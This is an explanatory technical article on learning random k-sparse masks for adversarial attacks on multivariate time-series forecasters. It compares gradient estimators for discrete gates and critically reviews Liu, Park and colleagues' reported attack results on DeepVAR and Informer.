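# Learning random k-sparse adversarial masks: replacing a hard limit on the number of attacked inputs with a limit on average

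## The problem: choosing which k inputs to attack

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the output wrong or moves it to where an attacker wants it. Most research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, where changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the predicted label. Forecasting models, which predict the future values of a time series from its past values, have the same weakness, but *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes research on this weakness as recent and relatively limited.

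An attacker normally works under limits, because an unlimited change is easy to spot or difficult to make. A size limit restricts how much any single value may change (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change). A limit on number allows at most k of the n inputs to change (a bound on the ℓ0 norm, the count of non-zero changes). A perturbation that changes only a few inputs is called sparse.

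Croce and Hein point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker limited only in the size of each change typically alters every pixel of an image a little, which hardly resembles anything that happens to real images. An attacker limited only in the number of changed pixels can give the chosen pixels any colour, so they stand out. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 1,024 pixels each, Croce and Hein's search method changed the label of nearly every test image, with a median of two altered pixels. For forecasting, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also imposes both limits, one on the fraction of time steps that change and one on the change per step.

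An attack that changes fewer inputs has to change each one more to do the same damage. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), an attack on energy forecasts altered only 40% of the time steps and did nearly as much damage as an attack on all of them, but it put more of the perturbation on each altered step.

In *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, Fan, Wu and colleagues write the change to each input as a product, δ_i = p_i × m_i, where p_i is the signed magnitude of the change and m_i is either 0 or 1. The vector m, called the mask, determines which inputs to attack, and p determines how much to change them. With four inputs, magnitudes (3, −1, 2, 5) and mask (1, 0, 0, 1), the perturbation is (3, 0, 0, 5). A mask with exactly k ones is called k-hot, and the rule that every mask has at most k ones is called a hard budget.

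### The forecasting attack

*Towards Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) poses the problem for models that forecast many series together. In its example, a financial institution forecasts the price of a client's stock. An adversary could try to spoil the forecast by trading in that stock, but this would be conspicuous. Trading in a handful of other stocks may work just as well, because their past prices also feed the forecast. This is called an indirect attack, because the attacker changes the forecast of one series by altering only the histories of others.

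The history x is a table with n rows, one per series, and T columns, one per time step. An "input", for the purpose of counting to k, is a whole row, so an attacker who alters a series at one hour or at ninety hours has used one unit of the budget either way. The model is DeepVAR, a neural network that returns a probability distribution over the future values y instead of a single forecast. Let I be the set of target series, χ(y) the quantity that the attacker wants to move (say, the value of series 1 at the last forecast step), and g the value that the attacker wants it to take. The attacker looks for a table of changes δ, of the same shape as x, that solves:

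minimise J(δ) = ‖E[χ(y)] − g‖², where y follows the model's forecast for x + δ,

subject to |δ_{i,t}| ≤ η for every series i and time t, s(δ) ≤ k, and δ_i = 0 for every i in I.

Here s(δ) is the number of rows of δ that contain any non-zero entry. The attacker tries to bring the expected forecast as close as possible to the goal while changing no value by more than η, changing at most k series, and leaving the target's own history unchanged.

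The attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, which Zhang and colleagues call white-box knowledge, and can therefore compute gradients. The attacker does not need to know the true future. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the goal g is half or double the model's own undisturbed prediction. The expectation in J is over a distribution too complicated to integrate exactly, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from samples and differentiate through the sampling. They take this approach from earlier attacks on probabilistic forecasters, including those in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020).

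The paper's Electricity dataset, for example, holds the hourly consumption of 370 customers, of whom the model covers ten. The attacker targets the model's forecast of the first customer's consumption 24 hours ahead, which is based on 96 hours of history, and may alter some of the other nine customers' series. The cap η is generous, at half the largest past value. If the largest reading in the history is 100 units, the attacker may move any reading by up to 50. Any stealth in this attack therefore comes more from altering few series than from making small changes.

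### Why the subset is the hard part

Once the attacker has chosen a subset, it can set the magnitudes in the usual way, by gradient descent with clipping at η. Choosing the subset is harder. Because a magnitude may be zero, attacking k series is never worse than attacking fewer, so the attacker need only compare subsets of exactly k. With nine candidates and k = 5 there are 126 subsets, few enough to run one optimisation for each and keep the best. With all 370 customers in the model and the same k there would be about 55 billion, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. Fan and colleagues describe the combined problem of choosing positions and magnitudes as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

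Sometimes a rule of thumb can replace the search. Zhang and colleagues, who attack time steps within a single series, found that the steps closest to the forecast are the most vulnerable, and they alter those by default. An attacker choosing among different series has no such natural order to follow. For example, nothing indicates in advance that altering customer 7's series would affect customer 1's forecast more than altering customer 4's.

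Gradient descent cannot directly find the subset either. Suppose the attacker gives every input a score and sets the mask to 1 for the k highest. With k = 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the mask is (1, 0, 0). Raising the second score to 0.61 doesn't change the mask, so the loss stays the same and its derivative is zero. The mask changes only when the second score passes 0.9, and the derivative does not exist at that point. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) describe this problem in an attack on images that uses such scores. Small changes to the scores usually left the mask unchanged, and the search got stuck. Part of their remedy is to redraw the scores at random if the attack is still failing and the mask has not changed for three iterations.

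One could instead differentiate J with respect to m_i as if m_i could take any value between 0 and 1. This derivative gives the effect of a very small change in m_i, but m_i can only be 0 or 1. In a neural network, the effect of a small change can differ from that of a full change between 0 and 1, even in sign.

The set of allowed perturbations is also hard to work with because it is not convex. With k = 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), changes two inputs and exceeds the limit.

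### Optimising first and selecting afterwards

Liu and colleagues offer two ways around the difficulty. The simpler one, their deterministic attack, ignores the limit on number until the end:

1. Start with δ = 0 and set the goal g from the model's undisturbed forecast.
2. Compute the gradient of J, take a step that lowers J, and clip every entry of δ to lie between −η and η. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations. This is projected gradient descent, and it acts on all rows at once.
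3. For each series outside the target set, add up the absolute changes over time: c_i = Σ_t |δ_{i,t}|.
4. Keep the k rows with the largest c_i and set every other row to zero, the target's rows included.

The last two steps should yield the k-row table nearest to the optimised one in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. That requires ranking the rows by their sums of squares, but the stated rule ranks them by their sums of absolute values. Of the rows (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the first has the larger sum of squares, 16 against 9, but the second has the larger absolute sum, 6 against 4, so the rule keeps the wrong one. This is probably a minor flaw, since neither sum measures how far a row moves the forecast, which is what matters. Two rows whose entries are all at the cap η tie on either measure even if the model relies heavily on one and hardly at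 all on the other.

A bigger problem with the procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, seems to be that step 2 also changes the target's own rows, which the attacker may not touch, and step 4 then discards those changes. A series' past is often the best predictor of its future, so much of the attack's effect during optimisation may come from changes that are later discarded. Setting the changes to those rows to zero after every gradient step would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

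An invented example shows how much weaker an attack can be when the attacker chooses the rows only after setting the magnitudes. Suppose nine candidate series each shift the forecast by the amount of their own change, the goal is a shift of 9, and the cap η on each change is 3. Gradient descent from zero raises every series by 1 and stops, because the goal is met. If k is 3, the attacker keeps three rows and gets a shift of 3. Raising those three rows to the cap would have reached 9, but they stopped at 1 because the other six were also contributing during the optimisation. Suppose the optimisation also includes the target's own history, with three times the weight of any other series. Gradient descent then raises the target's row by 1.5 and each of the others by 0.5. The attacker keeps three of the others, which shift the forecast by only 1.5.

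Rerunning the descent on only the chosen rows would correct the magnitudes but not the choice of rows, since the rows that contribute most when all rows are attacked together are not necessarily the best group of k.

Evidence from image attacks is similar, though the procedure is not quite the same. The attacks SparseFool and GreedyFool produce sparse perturbations but don't strictly control how many pixels they change. Zhong and Liu report that cutting their finished perturbations down to a fixed number of pixels makes them drastically weaker. Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent instead cuts back to k pixels after every step, so later steps can adjust the remaining pixels to work without the others. But Zhong and Liu find that this method is very likely to get trapped in a local maximum of the attacker's objective.

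Fan and colleagues optimise positions and magnitudes together by replacing the 0/1 condition with equivalent continuous constraints. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over target labels, their method changed 539 of an image's 3,072 colour values, and the change had a Euclidean size of 0.435. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which gradually drops unhelpful pixels, needed 603 values and a size of 0.805. Both attacks always succeeded. The margin over StrAttack was smaller (543 values and 0.524). Neither of the other attacks makes a single cut at the end, so these results support joint optimisation in general but do not measure how much the deterministic attack loses by making one.

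### From one mask to a distribution over masks

The other way around the difficulty is for the attacker to learn a probability distribution over masks and draw from it, instead of looking for one best mask. The inclusion probability r_i is the probability that the attacker changes input i, that is, the probability that m_i = 1. Because m_i is always 0 or 1, r_i is also the mean of m_i. The expected number of ones in the mask is therefore r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n, whether or not the entries of the mask depend on one another.

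The attacker can change the probability that a mask entry is on in small steps, which isn't possible with the entry itself. If the magnitudes are fixed and only one entry is random, on with probability r, the expected loss is r × J(on) + (1 − r) × J(off). Its derivative with respect to r is J(on) − J(off), the full effect of turning the entry on. With n random entries, the expected loss is a sum over as many as 2ⁿ masks, so in practice the attacker has to estimate it from samples. Liu and colleagues use a distribution called the sparse layer, in which each series has its own gate, a random on/off variable that is independent of the other gates. A series gets a random change from a Gaussian (normal) distribution if its gate is on, and no change if it is off.

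Once the mask is random, "at most k" can mean different things. The hard budget requires at most k ones in every draw. The average budget requires only that the expected number of ones, r_1 + … + r_n, be at most k. A rough compromise between the two is to require that the chance of drawing more than k ones be small, such as below 5%.

Attackers with the same inclusion probabilities meet the same average budget, but they may not all meet the hard budget. For example, with four inputs and k = 2, three different attackers can each include every input with probability ½. An attacker who picks one of the six possible pairs uniformly at random always changes exactly two inputs, so they meet the hard budget. An attacker who tosses a separate fair coin for each input changes two on average, but changes three or four with probability 5/16, or about 31% of the time. An attacker who tosses one fair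 coin for all four inputs changes either none or all of them, so they exceed the hard budget half the time.

Keeping to a limit with high probability doesn't guarantee keeping to it on average either. An attacker who changes two inputs out of a hundred in 95% of draws and all hundred in the remaining 5% nearly always stays within k = 2, but changes 6.9 inputs on average.

Liu and colleagues use the average budget, E[s(δ)] ≤ k. Their algorithm draws one perturbation and returns it without counting the series it alters, so an attack with k = 5 may alter three series in one draw and seven in another.

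The formula bounds only the expected number of ones in the mask, but the wording of Liu and colleagues' 2022 preprint obscures this. Its introduction describes a relaxation in which only the expectation of the attack vector, not the vector itself, has to be k-hot. If this were literally true of a random 0/1 mask, every r_i would be 0 or 1. An entry whose mean is 0 or 1 always takes that value, so the mask would be the same in every draw and nothing would be relaxed. The same passage also refers to a distribution over the "k-hot attack space", which wrongly suggests that every draw has exactly k ones. In their results, k = 5 means that the deterministic attack alters at most five series in every case, while the probabilistic attack alters at most five on average.

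## Getting a gradient through a random mask

In Liu and colleagues' probabilistic attack, the attacker can learn how much to change each series by ordinary gradient descent on the loss J. The attacker can't learn which series to change this way, because the gates that select them are step functions, and the ordinary gradient through a step function is zero. Liu and colleagues' description of the attack as "entirely differentiable" is therefore not literally true.

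The sparse layer's parameters β determine the mean μ and the spread σ of the Gaussian change to each series, and its parameters γ determine the inclusion probabilities r_i. To sample a change, the attacker draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes μ + σε. With ε held fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises the change by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 moves it by 0.01 × ε. The attacker can trace both effects through the forecasting model to J. The attacker gets this pathwise gradient by writing a random draw as a function of parameters and fixed noise, then differentiating that function.

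For the gate, the attacker draws another standard normal number u_i and switches series i on if Φ(u_i) ≤ r_i, where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most u. Suppose u_i = 0.2, so Φ(u_i) is about 0.579. The gate is then off at r_i = 0.50 and 0.55, and on at 0.58. As with a mask made from the k highest scores, the derivative with respect to r_i is zero everywhere except at the jump. Liu and colleagues describe their samples as differentiable transformations of normal noise, which is right for μ + σε but wrong for the gate.

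An attacker who relied only on automatic differentiation would therefore train β and leave γ at its random starting values. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues give requires only a "first-order optimization method", meaning one that uses gradients, for both β and γ. The paper does not specify an estimator for γ, so readers cannot tell which gradient was used for the gates, or whether the inclusion probabilities changed at all. A strong attack would not show that they had changed, because even with γ fixed, gradient descent would adjust the magnitudes under random masks, making them suited to attacking a few series at a time. That alone might beat a method that optimises all rows together and then cuts most of them.

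The gates also affect how well the magnitudes train. When gate i is off, the change to series i has no effect on J, so that draw gives no gradient for its μ and σ. A series with r_i = 0.05 gets a gradient for its magnitudes in only one draw out of twenty on average. While those magnitudes are poor, switching the gate on will appear to bring little benefit, and training may push r_i even lower. If one neural network produces the magnitudes for all the series, which the sparse layer allows, training on the other series may partly make up for this.

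### The average loss is smooth

The average loss over all masks changes continuously with r_i, even though each sampled mask changes in jumps. If the attacker raises r_i from 0.50 to 0.51 and reuses the same random numbers, gate i switches on in about one draw out of 100 and stays the same in the rest. The pathwise gradient misses these flips because it measures the effect of an infinitely small change in r_i on each draw, and such a change almost never flips the gate.

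*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) builds a general method on this kind of comparison. The method runs a random program at two nearby parameter settings with linked random choices, and concentrates computation on the runs whose outcomes differ.

With independent gates and fixed magnitudes, the expected loss is

F(r) = Σ_m J(m) × Π_i r_i^{m_i} (1 − r_i)^{1 − m_i},

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks. This is a polynomial in which no r_i appears to a power higher than one. The derivative with respect to r_i is still the loss with gate i on minus the loss with it off, as for a single random gate, but each of the two is now an average over the other gates.

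Take two inputs, and suppose that the damage to the forecast is 0 if the attacker changes neither, 1 if the attacker changes either one alone, and 4 if the attacker changes both. The expected damage is

r_1(1 − r_2) + r_2(1 − r_1) + 4r_1r_2 = r_1 + r_2 + 2r_1r_2.

The expected damage is 1 + 3r_2 with input 1 on and r_2 with it off. The difference, 1 + 2r_2, is the derivative of the expected damage with respect to r_1. Attacking input 1 therefore adds more damage when the attacker is more likely to change input 2 as well. When both probabilities are ½, the expected damage is 1.5 and the derivative is 2.

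Once the attacker has the derivatives with respect to r, the chain rule gives those with respect to γ, because r_i is a smooth function of γ. With nine candidate series there are 512 masks, so for any one draw of the magnitudes an attacker could run the model on every mask and compute the gradient exactly. With 369 candidates there are 2^369 masks, which is too many to run, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient by sampling.

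According to Arya and colleagues, a good estimator takes little compute, is unbiased (right on average) and has low variance (close to the true gradient in a typical draw). Bias can lead the attacker to the wrong inputs however long the training lasts, whereas noise tends to average out over many small steps of gradient descent.

### REINFORCE: crediting or blaming the whole mask

The score-function estimator, usually called REINFORCE, uses only the value of the loss:

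1. Draw a mask from the current probabilities.
2. Run the model with that mask and record the damage.
3. For each input, multiply the damage by 1/r_i if its gate was on, or by −1/(1 − r_i) if it was off.

The multiplier is the derivative of the log-probability of the gate's value, which statisticians call the score. In the example with both probabilities at ½, the multiplier is 2 or −2. The masks (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give estimates for input 1 of 0, 2, −2 and 8. These average 2, the true gradient, but the standard deviation of a single estimate is 3.7.

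Much of this noise comes from the size of the damage, and the attacker can remove some of it by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the damage before multiplying by the score. The score averages zero, so a baseline that does not depend on the current mask leaves the average estimate unchanged. With a baseline of 1.5, the expected damage, the four estimates become 3, −1, 1 and 5. They still average 2, but their standard deviation falls to 2.2. In practice the attacker doesn't know the expected damage, so it uses a moving average of recent losses. RLOO, one of the estimators for independent gates that Arya and colleagues list, draws several masks at once and uses the average loss of the others as each mask's baseline.

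Even with the best baseline, the noise in a REINFORCE estimate grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the mask selects each of nine series independently with probability ½, and each selected series adds 1 to the damage. The true derivative of the expected damage with respect to series 1's probability is 1. A single REINFORCE estimate with the ideal baseline also averages 1, but its standard deviation is 2.8, because it also depends on which of the other eight series were selected in that draw.

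Small budgets make the gradient estimate noisier. If an attacker spreads an average budget of five evenly over 370 series, each gate is on in about one draw in 74, and the multiplier in that draw is 74. Expressing the probabilities as log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), avoids such large multipliers but shrinks the true derivative by the same factor, so the noise is as large as before relative to the derivative.

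### Switching one gate at a time

The formula for the derivative also leads to a more direct estimate. The attacker draws the other gates at random, runs the model with gate i on and again with gate i off, and subtracts. In the two-input example, the result for input 1 is 1 if gate 2 is off and 3 if it is on, which averages 2 with a standard deviation of only 1. In the example with nine independent series, the result is always exactly 1 because the effects of the other eight series cancel in the subtraction.

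This is a simple case of what Arya and colleagues list as a measure-valued derivative. Its drawback is that the attacker must run the model once for the mask that was drawn and once more for each gate, which means ten runs for nine candidates and 370 for 369. BitFlip1, also on their list, saves computation by flipping a single randomly chosen gate in each draw and scaling up the result, but this adds noise.

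### Fractional masks

Another approach replaces the gate with one that can take values between 0 and 1, so that a pathwise gradient exists. The binary Concrete distribution does this with a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and a temperature τ:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + log u − log(1 − u))/τ)), where a = log(r/(1 − r)).

The value s is above ½ with probability r. At a high temperature τ, s is often far from both 0 and 1, but at a low temperature it is nearly always close to one of them. For example, with r = ½ and u = 0.6, s is 0.6 at τ = 1 and about 0.98 at τ = 0.1. Gumbel-softmax is the version for choosing one of several categories. It adds random noise to each category's score, divides the results by τ and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. With two categories, on and off, it reduces to binary Concrete.

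The attacker multiplies each series' perturbation by s, runs the model and differentiates through s. This gradient is unbiased for the expected loss with fractional masks, but the attacker wants the expected loss with masks of zeros and ones. In the example, suppose each input shifts the forecast by m_i and the damage is the square of the total shift, (m_1 + m_2)², which matches the example's damage for all four hard masks. The fractional mask (½, ½) then does damage 1, while two independent coin tosses do 1.5 on average. With both probabilities at ½, binary Concrete at τ = 1 gives an average derivative of 1.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, but the true value is 2.

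Lowering the temperature to 0.1 brings the average to 1.98 but raises the standard deviation to about 5.5, which makes the estimate noisier than REINFORCE's. The derivative of s with respect to r is 10 when u = 0.5 and almost zero when u = 0.9, so a few draws contribute nearly all of the gradient estimate.

The damage at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) does not determine the damage in between, where a neural network may behave oddly. Suppose the forecaster overreacts to partial changes in input 1, which adds 10m_1(1 − m_1) to the damage. This term is zero when m_1 is 0 or 1, so it doesn't change the damage from any hard mask. But with input 2 off, a search over fractional masks would settle near m_1 = 0.56, where the damage is about 2.8, and rounding m_1 up to 1 would reduce the damage to 1. If the extra term were negative instead, the search could start by turning input 1 off, even though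 turning it fully on does damage.

In a forecasting attack, a series altered at 56% strength is a legal perturbation, and the attacker could keep it. But every series with a fractional mask value counts as changed, which makes it difficult to stay within the budget. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, make a related point about masks that hide information from a model: only an exact zero hides an input completely, and any other value may let some of it through.

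They therefore use a hard Concrete distribution, which produces exact zeros. The attacker draws s as before, stretches it to a slightly wider interval, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. With r = ½ and τ = 0.1, about 44% of draws are exactly 0, 44% are exactly 1, and 12% are fractional. Only the fractional draws pass a gradient back to r, because a small change in r doesn't change a draw that has been clipped to 0 or 1.

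The probability of a non-zero value is a smooth function of the parameters with a simple formula, so an attacker can use it directly to limit the average number of altered series. This probability isn't equal to r. In this example it is 56%, so nine such gates would alter 5.0 series on average, while their values of r add up to only 4.5. An attacker who used the sum of r to meet the limit would therefore exceed it on average.

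De Cao and colleagues add a limit on the expected number of fractional values. When training ends, they fix the mask, setting each entry to 1 if its expected value is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. This suits their search for one good mask, but an attacker who wants to keep drawing different masks can't remove the remaining fractional values this way.

### Hard masks with soft derivatives

The straight-through estimator runs the model on an ordinary mask of zeros and ones. Only when computing the gradient does it pretend that the mask was soft:

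1. Draw a hard mask and run the model with it.
2. Compute how fast the loss would change if m_i moved slightly from its value of 0 or 1.
3. Multiply this slope by the derivative of the soft mask, for which the simplest choice is r_i itself.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give a gradient estimate for every gate, including those that were off. In the forecasting attack, the slope for a gate that was off is the effect of adding a tiny part of that series' proposed change. The mask used in the model contains only 0s and 1s, but the method still assumes that the slope at 0 or 1 indicates the effect of the whole step from 0 to 1.

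With damage (m_1 + m_2)², the slope for input 1 is 2(m_1 + m_2). When the probabilities r_1 and r_2 are both ½, the slope averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4. This average is correct, but only because r_1 is ½. If r_1 is 0.1 and r_2 is still ½, the true derivative is still 2, but the slope averages 1.2 because input 1 is off in most draws, and the curve is flatter there.

The table gives the results for input 1 when both probabilities are ½ and the damage is (m_1 + m_2)². Each estimate needs only one draw, though switching the gate requires two runs of the model.

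| Estimator | Average (true value 2) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 2 | 3.7 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Gate 1 on, then off | 2 | 1.0 |
| Binary Concrete, τ = 1 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Binary Concrete, τ = 0.1 | 1.98 | 5.5 |
| Straight-through | 2 (1.2 if r_1 = 0.1) | 1.4 |

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, attribute the bias of the straight-through estimator to a crude numerical approximation, which estimates the difference between two values of the loss from the slope at one end. ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, uses the average of the slopes at both ends. For a loss that is quadratic in each gate, like the one in the example, this average gives the exact difference. But a single draw gives the slope at only one end, so ReinMax weights that slope by how rarely that end is drawn. For a single gate at temperature 1, their formula divides the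 slope by 2r_i if the gate is on and by 2(1 − r_i) if it is off. With r_1 = 0.1 and r_2 = ½, the mean of the estimates is 2, which is correct, but their standard deviation is 4.6, compared with 1.2 for the straight-through estimator.

### Comparisons on trained models

De Cao and colleagues compared REINFORCE with hard Concrete masks in 2021. Their task was to find a few hidden units in a language model that control whether it continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. The mask selects which of the model's 1,300 units to overwrite, and a learned vector supplies the new values, so the problem has the same two parts as a sparse attack. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the model give the other form of the verb a higher probability.

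With the same limit on the share of units, hard Concrete masks succeeded on 92.3% of sentences with 4.3 units on average, and training took half an hour. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline succeeded on 87.6% with 6.0 units and took 3.6 hours. Under a looser limit, REINFORCE reached 100% but used 20 units and took 5.2 hours. Hard Concrete clearly did better on that task, but the result is weaker evidence against unbiased estimators in general, because a moving average is one of the simplest baselines and De Cao and colleagues did not test estimators such as RLOO.

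More recent work has tried to reduce bias and variance together. REBAR runs the model on related hard and fractional masks, and uses the fractional results to cancel some of the variance in REINFORCE without adding bias. Gumbel-Rao keeps the hard choice fixed and averages the soft derivative over several noise draws that all lead to that choice. In theory, its gradient estimate has the same average as that of the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax and less variance, but Wang and Bui report that it takes about three times as long to run as the simpler estimators.

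Wang and Bui measured the noise in gradient estimates for a variational autoencoder with a discrete code. This kind of network compresses data into a code and reconstructs the data from it. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They then replaced ReinMax's noisiest part with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowered the variance but brought back some bias. A further version uses the correlation between estimators to correct part of that bias. Both versions trained autoencoders better than plain ReinMax, so the lower variance was worth some extra bias there.

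Arya and colleagues report that no single estimator works well in every setting. Their new estimators greatly reduced variance in problems from queueing, finance and genetics. Neither they nor Wang and Bui tested masks for adversarial attacks, where the step from off to on can be unusually large. Under the generous cap that Liu and colleagues set, the slope at one end of the step may be a poor estimate of the total effect, which counts against using the straight-through estimator in their attack. With only nine candidate series, an attacker could feasibly run the model ten times per draw and measure each gate's effect directly.

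## What the forecasting experiments found

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022; published at ICLR 2023 as *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*) tested the deterministic attack and the sparse layer on four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a DeepVAR model on ten of its time series.

| Dataset | What each series records | Series available | History and horizon | Forecast under attack |
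|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Hourly occupancy of a San Francisco car lane | 963 | 96 and 24 hours | Series 1 and 5, last two steps |
| Electricity | Hourly consumption of one customer | 370 | 96 and 24 hours | Series 1, last step |
| Taxi | New York taxi rides at one location, every 30 minutes | 1,214 | 48 and 12 hours | Series 1, last step |
| Wiki | Daily views of one Wikipedia page | 2,000 | 120 and 30 days | Series 1, last step |

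The experiments tested both attacks with k = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and kept the cap η at half the largest past value. Each attack tried to either halve or double the undisturbed forecast, and the reported results are for whichever goal produced the larger error. On three of the datasets, the attacker has nine series to choose from, so k = 9 allows all of them. Traffic has two target series, which leaves only eight.

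Their main measure of error is the weighted quantile loss (wQL). They summarise DeepVAR's forecast distribution by nine quantiles. The quantile q at level α is the value that the truth should fall below with probability α, according to the model. For each level,

wQL(α) = 2 × Σ [α × max(x − q, 0) + (1 − α) × max(q − x, 0)] / Σ |x|,

where x is the true value. They then average over α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Suppose the truth is 100. A 0.9 quantile of 120 gives a loss of 0.04, while one of 80 gives 0.36, because the truth should rarely lie above the 0.9 quantile. If a model puts all nine quantiles at 130, its wQL is 0.30, the same as its relative error. A model that always forecasts zero has a wQL of exactly 1. So does a model that would have been exactly right, and certain of it, if an attacker had not doubled its forecast.

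DeepVAR comes from work that Salinas and colleagues published in 2019–20, although Liu and colleagues called it state of the art. The attack results date from 2022–23, before large pretrained forecasters became common.

### Damage to undefended models

The table gives the average wQL of models without any defence.

| Dataset | Attack | None | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
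| Electricity | Deterministic | 0.2853 | 0.3410 | 0.4559 | 0.5770 | 0.6687 | 0.8282 |
| Electricity | Random | 0.2909 | 0.4364 | 0.7245 | 0.9143 | 0.9991 | 1.0317 |
| Wiki | Deterministic | 0.1645 | 0.2430 | 0.2771 | 0.4260 | 0.5173 | 0.6276 |
| Wiki | Random | 0.1748 | 0.3255 | 0.4080 | 0.5336 | 0.6547 | 0.8463 |
| Taxi | Deterministic | 1.2135 | 1.3152 | 1.6389 | 2.0317 | 2.3695 | 2.5605 |
| Taxi | Random | 1.2118 | 1.4598 | 1.5659 | 1.9123 | 2.2915 | 2.4815 |
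| Traffic | Deterministic | 0.2283 | 0.2190 | 0.2150 | 0.2772 | 0.3620 | 0.4635 |
| Traffic | Random | 0.2283 | 0.2428 | 0.2219 | 0.2719 | 0.3529 | 0.4075 |

Indirect attacks work on these models. On Electricity, altering one other customer's history raised the error in the first customer's forecast by 20% with the deterministic attack and 50% with the random one. With k = 5, the increases were 102% and 214%.

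Liu and colleagues conclude that the random attack is in general the more effective of the two, especially for small k. It did more damage at every k on Electricity and Wiki, but only at k = 1 on Taxi and only at k = 1 and k = 3 on Traffic. The Traffic result at k = 3 means little, because both attacks left the forecast slightly more accurate than no attack did. The claim about small k fits Taxi and Traffic but not Electricity, where the random attack's lead was 28% at k = 1, 59% at k = 3 and 25% at k = 9, or Wiki, where the lead shows no trend.

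The error bars are wide. At k = 5 on Electricity, the two averages are 0.5770 ± 0.3218 and 0.9143 ± 0.3235. Liu and colleagues don't define the ± figures or report the number of test cases. If the figures are standard deviations across test cases, the gap is about one standard deviation, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the number of cases. On Taxi at k = 5, the gap is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the deterministic attack's lead there may be due to chance.

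The baselines for the two attacks also differ slightly. On Wiki, the error without an attack is 0.1645 in the deterministic tests and 0.1748 in the random ones, though it shouldn't depend on which attack follows. Each forecast comes from 100 random samples, which may explain some of the difference. With k = 5 on Wiki, the deterministic attack multiplied its baseline error by 2.6 and the random attack by 3.1, so the ranking doesn't change. On Electricity, the random attack also did more damage at every k by two other measures, based on the relative error of the average forecast.

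The Taxi results have a more basic problem because even without an attack, the model's wQL is 1.21, which is worse than always forecasting zero. These results therefore provide little evidence about how attacks affect working models.

### Where the random attack's lead comes from

At least part of the random attack's lead on Electricity and Wiki must come from something other than the sparse layer choosing better series. At k = 9, the deterministic attack keeps all nine series that it may alter, so it has no selection to make, but the random attack still did 25% more damage on Electricity and 35% more on Wiki.

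One possible explanation for the extra damage is that the deterministic attack wastes changes on the target's own history. The sparse layer sets those changes to zero in every draw, so the magnitudes it learns never depend on them. Another is that the random attack may exceed the cap on the size of changes. The published algorithm takes the cap η as an input and is presented as respecting it, but no step clips the perturbation, and a Gaussian draw can exceed any cap. If the code also omitted clipping, some of the extra damage came from larger changes. Rerunning the deterministic attack with the target's rows held at zero, and clipping both attacks in the same way, could separate these explanations.

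The results on Taxi and Traffic raise the opposite question of why a random attack would do worse than a deterministic one. A fixed perturbation of at most k series also satisfies the average budget, so the best random attack is at least as strong as the best deterministic one. Apart from sampling noise, the random attack can do worse only if training failed to find a stronger attack or the sparse layer could not represent one.

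Liu and colleagues also tested only the deterministic attack on Traffic with a different target, the first forecast step of series 1 alone. The error rose at every k, from 0.2731 without an attack to 0.2902 at k = 1 and 0.6479 at k = 9. The weak results at small k in the main Traffic test therefore seem to come more from the choice of target than from any general resistance in the dataset.

A further experiment tested whether the attacker needs the joint model, DeepVAR. With k = 1 on Electricity, the deterministic attack picks series 5. Liu and colleagues computed an attack on series 5 using DeepAR, which forecasts each series from its own past, and fed the altered history to DeepVAR. The wQL for series 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they computed the attack on DeepVAR itself, the wQL rose to 0.390, an increase three times as large. So an attacker who wants to spoil one series' forecast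 by altering another gains a lot from knowing how the model connects the two.

### Sparse attacks on other forecasters

Liu and colleagues repeated the Traffic test on Informer, a Transformer-based forecaster that predicts single values instead of a distribution. They ran only the deterministic attack. The mean squared error for a 24-hour horizon barely changed at k = 1, but rose from 0.055 to 0.339 at k = 5 and to 1.314 at k = 9.

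Zhang and colleagues cite this work in their 2025 study of six pretrained forecasters, but they do not test the sparse layer. Each model forecasts a single series, so the attacker chooses which time steps to attack. The researchers average their results over limits from a quarter of the time steps to all of them, which mixes sparse attacks with dense ones. On electricity data, projected gradient descent raised the error of TimesFM by 27 times its original value, but raised the errors of TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai by 19%, 18% and 31%.

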